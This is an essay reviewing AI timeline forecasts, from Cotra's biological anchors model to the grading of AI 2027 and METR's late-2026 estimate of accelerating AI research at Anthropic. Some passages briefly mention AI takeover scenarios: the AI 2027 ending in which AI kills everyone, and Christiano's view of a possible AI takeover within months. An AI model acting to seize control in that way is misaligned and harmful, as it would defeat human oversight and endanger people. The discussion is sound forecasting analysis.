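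Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, is still unresolved. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on it. Language models have passed the five-minute and fifteen-minute versions of the test that Jones and Bergen ran. The bet requires two-hour interviews, which are much harder, but with three years left the forecast looks far more plausible than it did to most people in 1999.

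### The biological anchors model

Moravec and Kurzweil asked when a computer could run as fast as a brain. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), became the most influential forecast of its kind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, says the approach treats computation as the key bottleneck.

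Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain does from birth to adulthood |
| Evolution | The computation done by all animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes |
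| Neural network | Training a network about as powerful as the brain, in versions with short, medium and long horizons |

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in thirty years (roughly 10⁹ seconds). Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³. By this estimate, a human-level machine would need only ten times as much computation as GPT-3, which is a good reason to suspect that the estimate is too low. It leaves out the effect of evolution, which gives a baby's brain a structure that an untrained network lacks.

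The horizon in the last row is how long the system has to act before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. If the horizon is an hour instead of a second, testing each change takes 3,600 times as much computation. Cotra considered horizons from seconds to years.

She then gave each anchor a weight. The weights added up to 90%, and the remaining 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was too low.

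Cotra's growth estimate had three parts: how much a developer would spend on training, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Multiplying the three gives effective compute. For each year, the model gives the probability that a developer can afford enough effective compute to train transformative AI (TAI). Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. More aggressive settings moved the median to 2040, and more conservative ones moved it to 2090. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040.

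In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published a successor model in which AI that can do part of the work of AI research speeds up the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. The feedback from AI-assisted research moved the median about ten years earlier, to 2043.

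### Checking the growth terms

In February 2026 Scott Alexander looked back at Cotra's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He drew on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data.

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centers. Their large error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the figure since then has been about 200%. The table shows yearly growth. Alexander doesn't give the expected figure for raw computation, so it is calculated here from the other two.

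| | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computation | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Time to grow by twelve orders of magnitude | 21.6 years | 11.7 years |

Using Cotra's estimates, Alexander puts the distance between GPT-3 and AGI at roughly twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. The last row gives the years needed to cover that distance at the expected growth of 3.6 times a year (12 / log₁₀ 3.6) and the observed growth of 10.7 times a year (12 / log₁₀ 10.7). Correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress gives 13 years, so that figure accounts for most of the error. Counting from 2020, the expected rate leads to about 2041 and the observed rate to about 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2041 partly because she assumed that growth in spending would eventually slow.

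The expected rate may be too high. Crox put growth in the original version of Davidson's model at about 2.5-fold a year, which would mean a wait of 30 years. Crox put observed growth at about 12-fold a year, which would shorten the wait to 11 years.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of programs that classify images. A program from 2019 needed 44 times less computation than one from 2012 to reach the same accuracy. The computation needed had halved about every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers had been working directly on the image benchmark and could not yet do that for transformative AI.

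Her reasoning for the adjustment was sensible, and using 68% would still have given a wait of 18 years. The main problem was the choice of evidence. Alexander explains that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and that image classification was by then an easy task, for which researchers had already made the simplest improvements.

The observed figure is also an estimate, and is less direct than a price or a budget. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models has been falling about threefold a year, with "great uncertainty". *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a figure of about 3.5-fold, using a different method. Both estimates are so far above 1.3-fold that the conclusion about Cotra's error still holds.

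### How the objections held up

The best criticism of Cotra's model at the time came from the blogger Nostalgebraist, who pointed out that its forecast for algorithms, where the error turned out to be, rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". Nostalgebraist also complained that the elaborate model came down to one assumption, that Moore's law (the steady fall in the cost of computation) would continue, but that assumption turned out not to matter very much.

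Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because Cotra had used single values for the rates at which computation got cheaper and algorithms improved, although nobody knew either rate precisely. If she had allowed algorithmic progress to range from 30% to 200% a year, the wait for a gain of twelve orders of magnitude would have ranged from about 13 to 22 years, and early dates would have received much more than 10% probability. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed.

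Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach because he didn't trust the anchors and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. Extrapolating from the engines of 1900, for example, would not have helped anyone who didn't yet know how to build an airplane. Alexander replies that no such change has happened and that AI has mostly improved along predictable curves since 2020. The one exception came around 2024, when developers learned to get better answers by letting models compute for longer before responding, but he considers this too small to be the revolution Yudkowsky had in mind.

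Some readers found this defense of Cotra too generous and argued that the change in 2024 was the kind Yudkowsky had described. Each earlier generation of GPT took about 100 times as much training computation as the last, but GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much as GPT-4, so much of the improvement must have come from other sources. Others answered that long computation at the time of use soon becomes expensive and can't replace growth in training for long. The critics have the stronger argument about the model, because training computation alone no longer explains why reasoning systems improve, even though these systems are still large neural networks and so aren't the airplane in Yudkowsky's analogy.

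The same critics objected to how Alexander treats the anchors. More than 90% of the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, which are tiny, extremely numerous worms, and it is hard to see what their computation has to do with the computation needed to train a machine. Alexander says this hardly matters, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and the most plausible one is near the average. The critics think a method that produces an absurd estimate at one end gives little reason to trust the estimates in the middle. They are right that an average isn't reliable just because its extremes cancel out. But at the observed growth rate, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about one year, so the anchors would have to be wrong by many orders of magnitude to distort the forecast as much as the growth rate did.

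Yudkowsky also argued that if the current method would take until the 2050s, people would probably find a better one first, so the predicted date for AGI should be earlier either way. That argument looks good now, though he offered few numbers. The closest he came to giving a date was a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030, which hasn't been decided yet.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended a more modest reading of the model in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If the calculation only gives a rough latest plausible date, an earlier arrival doesn't refute it. This is a reasonable way to use the model, but Cotra also published probabilities, and readers quoted the 2052 median as a forecast.

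### The requirement is still a guess

Crox updated the inputs to Davidson's model, which moved its date for AGI from 2040 to about 2030. Alexander attributes this shift to Epoch AI's growth figures, but those figures alone moved the date only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox's guess that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, effective compute has to grow about a millionfold between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them, so the guess sharply lowered the estimate of what AGI needs, from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². Crox himself called this judgment about current systems hard to ground in data.

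Alexander also tries to test the requirement, using time horizons measured by the research organization METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the system can complete half the time. Systems passed horizons of seconds long ago without becoming AGI, and Alexander concludes that this rules out Cotra's shortest horizon. But Cotra's horizon was the delay before feedback during training, and language models get much of their training by guessing the next word, where feedback is immediate. If models trained this way can do tasks that take people hours, that is, if anything, evidence for the short horizon.

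Alexander thinks Cotra's date was about twenty years too late, mainly because most forecasters now expect AGI sooner, between the late 2020s and the 2040s. This compares one forecast with others, some of which use the same growth figures. The corrected model's agreement with current opinion is therefore much weaker evidence for the model than the arrival of AGI would be.

People may also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Cotra's standard was very demanding: using the AI everywhere it was profitable would have to make the world economy grow 20–30% a year, about ten times as fast as it does now. If AI that met this standard came in 2045, Cotra's forecast of 2052 would be off by seven years and the corrected model's forecast of 2030 by fifteen, even though the growth rates in her model were wrong.

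## Recent forecasts scored against events

Six years were long enough to check the growth rates in Cotra's model, but not her date for transformative AI. Other forecasters have asked narrower questions that can be settled within months or a few years, such as how well AI will do on a particular test. Many forecasts of AGI rest on a belief about how fast AI is improving, and the answers show whether that belief has held up so far, though a forecaster can be right about these questions and still be wrong about AGI.

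### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters and the others were experts in one of these fields. The organizers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether people who forecast the near future well held any particular view of the distant future.

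By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability they gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
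| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad question asked for the year in which AI would win gold. If we treat it as a yes-or-no question about whether this would happen by July 2025, the Brier scores (where lower is better) are:

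Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The two groups' scores are close, although the experts thought gold almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did. The difference is clearer in betting odds, which were about 42 to 1 against gold for the superforecasters and about 11 to 1 against for the experts.

The four mistakes were related. Language models improved faster than most people expected, and a forecaster who did not foresee this would probably have got all four questions wrong.

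Over all 38 questions, the difference in accuracy between the experts and the superforecasters was small and not statistically significant. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in green technology as well as in AI, but their green technology forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. People who work on a technology seem to tend to expect more of it, and for AI in these years, the higher expectations were more accurate.

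Individual participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend rule.

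People's accuracy on the resolved questions also barely correlated with their views about long-term risks, so short-term records offered little help in settling arguments about the distant future. However, with only 38 questions, most of them not about AI, a modest correlation could have gone unnoticed.

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. His opinion is a crude test of whether AGI has arrived, but using it guarantees an answer.

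### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern

The questions in the Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 were all about AI. To test for bias, Prieto checked how much probability each forecast had placed below the true value. If forecasters have no bias, these percentages should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and they were across all 69 resolved questions.

That result hid two opposite errors. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto pointed out problems with interpreting this as evidence that AI was improving faster than people expected but having less effect on the world. The computing questions were partly about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months depends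 on conference deadlines.

The forecasts were not very accurate either. About 70% of them scored better than a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the possible range, and their average score was well below Metaculus's usual standard, despite prize money. They were no worse on questions due in two years than on those due within one year. Most of the questions came due before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT, so the results provide little evidence about the period since.

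The website AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI scored them. Most participants came from the site's newsletter and its followers on X. Half of all participants expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
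|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
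| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some of these forecasts were less bold than the starting values suggest, because some participants knew that OpenAI's o3 model had since raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 72%.

This group overestimated progress on one of the five benchmarks, clearly underestimated it on two, and underestimated revenue by almost half. Those results would be surprising if people expected AGI soon only because they fell for hype. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, because the companies were already earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Many participants also assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold.

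Participants did less well at predicting how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. The median participant gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to conclude much from.

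People in the survey who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. This makes sense if the two groups disagree mainly about what benchmarks mean. Someone can correctly predict that a model will score 80% on a test of fixing software and still think such tests leave out most of what a programmer does.

### How "AI 2027" is holding up

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most closely watched forecast of recent years, is a story published in April 2025. It describes month by month how a fictional American company called OpenBrain might develop superintelligence. In the story, AI takes over all of the company's programming early in 2027 and is far beyond human ability by the end of that year. In one ending, people slow down and keep control, and in the other, AI kills everyone. The computational linguist Emily Bender called it "Big Tech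 fan fiction".

The title misled many readers about the forecast. The writers later added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A person might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come after 2028.

The AI 2027 scenario contains many checkable numbers, such as benchmark scores and company revenues. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared these with actual events to calculate a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario has the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, after about six months, so the pace on this measure was roughly a third.

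In a post grading its scenario AI 2027, the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but scores on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, were well behind it. A preliminary analysis added to the post in July 2026 raised the overall figure to about 75%, and by August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%.

These percentages depend heavily on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped the predictions into categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They thought the categories were a better guide, but the choice is a judgment call. The pace calculated for a single prediction can also vary with the baseline. The time horizon of AI systems on programming tasks was growing at 1.04 times the rate in the forecasting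 model behind the story, but at only 0.66 times the rate on their published graph, because the graph contained an error.

The scenario places some events at the start of 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the predicted pace, those events would take about 32 months and happen at the end of 2027. The events at the end of the scenario would take about 51 months and happen in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after allowing for this they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

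People outside the group have reached similar conclusions about the numbers. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes a check by MIT Technology Review, which found that the story was largely right about revenue, data center spending, power use, and AI's programming and hacking abilities, but did badly on society, the economy and regulation. Johannes Haus, a consultant who divided the story into 66 testable claims, had recently put progress at about 70% of what it predicted.

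This is a good record for such a detailed forecast, but it covers the part of the story that was easiest to get right. Up to the end of 2026, the story mostly continues existing trends. The controversial part is 2027, when AI begins to improve itself very quickly. In 2025 Matthew Barnett, who expected much slower economic change, predicted that the story would look roughly correct until around 2029. Since even someone who rejects the ending expected the early part to look right, its accuracy is weak evidence for the ending.

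### The authors' changing dates

The group behind *AI 2027*, now called the AI Futures Project, regularly publishes new forecasts. Most of them are about when an AI company will have an "automated coder", which means the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The table gives the median dates of the group's two longest-standing forecasters.

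| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April 2025, the group's rough median for a similar milestone, a "superhuman coder", was 2028. Its dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again, though the size of the first move is hard to measure exactly because the milestones differ. By early 2026, the group had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research when the story came out.

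The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the return to earlier dates. The time horizon had kept growing quickly with new models, and Kokotajlo now thought it was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who still predicted early dates.

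Some of the change came from Kokotajlo's impressions. He had thought that an automated coder would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced this to one year. With the length of tasks AI can complete doubling every four months, that reduction accounts for about six months (4 × log₂ 3) of a total change of roughly a year and a half.

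By August the group had found a method it liked better. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If *U* is today's uplift, *A* is the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and the quantity *U* − 1 doubles every *D* months, the wait in months is

t = D × log₂[(A − 1) / (U − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling every five months. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which leads to May 2028. (His overall median was earlier because he also used other methods.)

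The forecast date is sensitive to today's uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4. The formula gives a date of May 2029 for an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 for an uplift of 4.

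The ranges around these medians are very wide. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. His colleague Brendan Halstead's range ran from January 2027 to January 2050. All three forecasts assumed that the companies would go as fast as they technically could.

### The November revision

On November 5, METR published an investigation into how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, where they had access to internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews with employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

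Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, by METR's estimate, Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores had recently grown 1.9 times as fast as before, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

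Outsiders cannot fully check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, the speedup in labor has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times. Because good ideas also become harder to find, Cotra estimates that labor has to speed up roughly ten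 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about twelve times.

The AI Futures Project responded within days. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its previous rate, and that this put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their most aggressive model, published less than three months earlier, had put the chance of this by November below 4%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected slower progress, with a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

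Events could be five months ahead of the story after moving at 70–90% of its pace because the pace is an average over many measures since April 2025, while the November figure covers only how much AI is speeding up AI progress. The story doesn't reach the November level of speedup until about April 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had judged AI's contribution to software research to be behind the story. That contribution may have jumped in nine months, but the estimates are also rough enough for some of the change to be noise.

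The group expected a "superhuman AI researcher", able to replace the best human researchers, in 2027, based on several simple calculations. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's judgment about which research to pursue gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, but doing the same with staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

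These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most extend recent trends at Anthropic, and two use what the company or its staff reported about their own productivity. Lifland and colleagues wrote the post quickly and warned that it might contain modeling errors, though they doubted these would undermine the main conclusions. They also couldn't say with confidence why their earlier model had been wrong. That model gave the actual outcome less than a 4% chance, so it needs some correction, and its new date of February 2027 deserves less trust than the simpler extrapolations.

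### What company leaders said

People who run AI companies have strong reasons to sound optimistic, because they need investors, staff and customers. Their forecasts are also the ones most people hear. A user of the forum LessWrong, jessicata, collects forecasts like these every year and grades those that have come due.

In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The audit's verdict is "mostly false", with the caveat that AI's uneven abilities make the comparison difficult. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year, and "if it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure".

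That second deadline is the end of 2026, and the forecast will almost certainly fail. AI is now better than nearly everyone at mathematics, but Musk's definition requires it to beat the best people at everything. Even the AI Futures Project, whose dates are among the earliest, gives only a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Musk expressed no uncertainty in his forecast, saying "for sure".

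Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the narrower prediction in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. The six months ended in September 2025, and the audit marks the prediction "false in the relevant sense".

Readers of the audit argued about what Amodei meant. He might have meant lines of code, which are a poor measure of work because a simple script can generate millions of them. One reader checked the transcript and found that he had been discussing jobs, which suggests he meant economically useful code. Another linked to an evaluation that found the claim false even at Anthropic.

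Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of the code has since come true at Anthropic, about a year late. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that the company stated in a securities filing that its model had written over 90% of its code contributions that month, eighteen months after Amodei spoke. The figure covers only one company, which makes the tool and has every reason to use it, so it doesn't show that he was right about code in general. Writing 90% of the code is also much less than doing 90% of a programmer's job, as Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work.

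AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve predictions, five of which had come due by August 2026. The only correct one was that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The other four were Musk's forecast for 2025, Amodei's forecast about code, Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and an old prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Five predictions are a tiny sample, and the site deliberately picks the most prominent ones.

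### Too fast or too slow?

jessicata's audit concludes that people who made predictions about 2025 mostly expected too much of AI. Of the eleven it grades, nine were false, and eight of those nine had been too optimistic about AI. The exception was jessicata's own prediction that a particular word puzzle, or a close variant, would still defeat language models.

In October 2026, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Todd compared eighteen months of AI progress with the forecasts of superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, company leaders and himself. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done somewhat better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders had mostly overestimated it. By his estimate, someone who expected the leaders'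 six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. Amodei's prediction about code, at least as applied to Anthropic, falls at the end of that range.

The two reviews differ first in whose forecasts they cover. The audit is a convenience sample of eleven striking statements, many of them from social media. jessicata points out that this sampling favors optimists. One statement was that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months. Todd relied mostly on panels, which collect answers from all their members, including those who expect nothing remarkable.

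Forecasts of AI scores on the FrontierMath benchmark show how much accuracy depends on who is asked. In August 2025 Todd joined LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI had passed 32% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey had a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was almost exactly right, even though they had answered months earlier than Todd.

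The reviews also cover different periods. The audit stops at the end of 2025, but many of the largest errors in Todd's review come from 2026. Most of the LEAP panel thought AI would complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the rate had reached $100 billion by July.

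The audit's verdicts mostly don't show how far off a forecast was. It marks false an enthusiast's prediction that gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of mathematical challenges, in 2025. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, nine months after the deadline, although validating the result could take several years. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of these problems, in November. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher had expected a result like this in about 2054, and Todd himself had given it only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The enthusiast's forecast was much closer than the researchers', but only the enthusiast's was marked false.

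This comparison is slightly biased toward the optimists because of censoring. We know how far off the slow forecasts were because the events they predicted have happened, but Musk's error can't be measured yet and could turn out to be two years or 20 years.

Todd's conclusion also holds better for some subjects than for others. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He says he underestimated progress partly because he doubted that the faster pace since 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

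In January 2026, Cotra gave five tasks about an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year, and another five about a 20% chance. Those probabilities imply that about five of the ten would be within reach by then (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). When she scored the forecasts in mid-August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), about four already were, and she judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

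Mathematics was furthest ahead. Several systems had achieved perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, and AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, though Cotra wasn't sure that it could write up its results well enough for a top journal. But no AI had planned a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish, and she couldn't find clear evidence of one organizing a child's birthday party. (Two AI models helped her with the scoring, and she sometimes overruled them.)

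### Where forecasts stand at the end of 2026

METR's findings led many people to move their forecasts earlier, by very different amounts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, below the AI Futures Project's estimate, and thinks some people are overreacting. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz argues that many who changed their minds in November should have done so earlier, because the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months.

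Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, still expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, a decade or more later than the AI Futures Project's dates. But he took the possibility of much faster progress seriously, giving about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In 2025 he had given only about a 30% chance that AI would fully automate remote work within ten years.

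Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with the early forecasts in another way. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think the speed at which people and organizations change will determine when its effects arrive. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check and its performance on open-ended tasks.

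The evidence so far fits their view fairly well. Forecasters have underestimated AI most in mathematics and other areas where answers are easy to check, and the effects on GDP and employment have been small. Revenue fits less well, since customers started paying for AI much sooner than even enthusiasts expected. Their position is also harder to score than Erdil's, because it has no date and could be right even if AI replaced the best human researchers in 2027.

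## Why the expectation lasted for decades

In the 1960s, Simon and Minsky expected machines to match people within a generation, and many company leaders expect something similar today. But hardly anyone published a date for human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, so it isn't obvious that researchers held this expectation the whole time.

### The quiet years

The best-known collection of AI predictions has only three from that period. Muehlhauser also knew of no survey of researchers' timelines between 1972 and 2005.

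The field was growing in the 1970s. The historian Thomas Haigh reports in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the main American computing society's special interest group on AI went from 1,241 members in 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, to 3,500 by mid-1978. Almost none of the thousands of people interested in AI published a prediction of when it would match human intelligence.

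Researchers may no longer have expected artificial general intelligence soon. Nearly three-quarters of those surveyed in 1972 already thought it would take more than 20 years. Nils Nilsson later wrote that in the 1970s the field turned from general problem solvers to expert programs, partly because general systems were "very hard" to build. Some researchers may also have been embarrassed. The historian Daniel Crevier says older researchers realized that their schedule had been far too optimistic and learned to guard against exaggeration.

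In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh recounts that Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained that nobody talked about replicating "the full gamut of human intelligence any more". He saw a retreat into specialized problems.

Most researchers stopped predicting that AGI was near, though many still believed it was possible and a few calculated dates from computing power. In the 1990s a group of futurists, mostly outside the main laboratories, began to discuss AGI constantly. Any explanation of why the expectation lasted has to cover this revival as well as the quiet years before it.

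### What expert systems did

The 1980s boom was mainly about expert systems, which imitated specialists' decisions. The most famous was R1, also known as XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers ordered DEC's VAX computers to their own requirements, and some combinations of parts didn't work, so technical editors had to check every order and write assembly instructions. DEC had tried and failed to automate this work with ordinary software.

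R1 stored its knowledge as rules, each with a condition and an action to take if an order met that condition. It applied the matching rules and added the results to a specification until the specification was complete. Haigh says in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the first version had 480 rules and that the system shortened delivery times by months.

According to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, R1 had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95–98% accuracy, and saved $25 million a year. A textbook that Muehlhauser quotes puts the saving at $40 million. The figures may differ in what they cover, since Haigh says that DEC claimed more than $40 million for R1 and a related system together.

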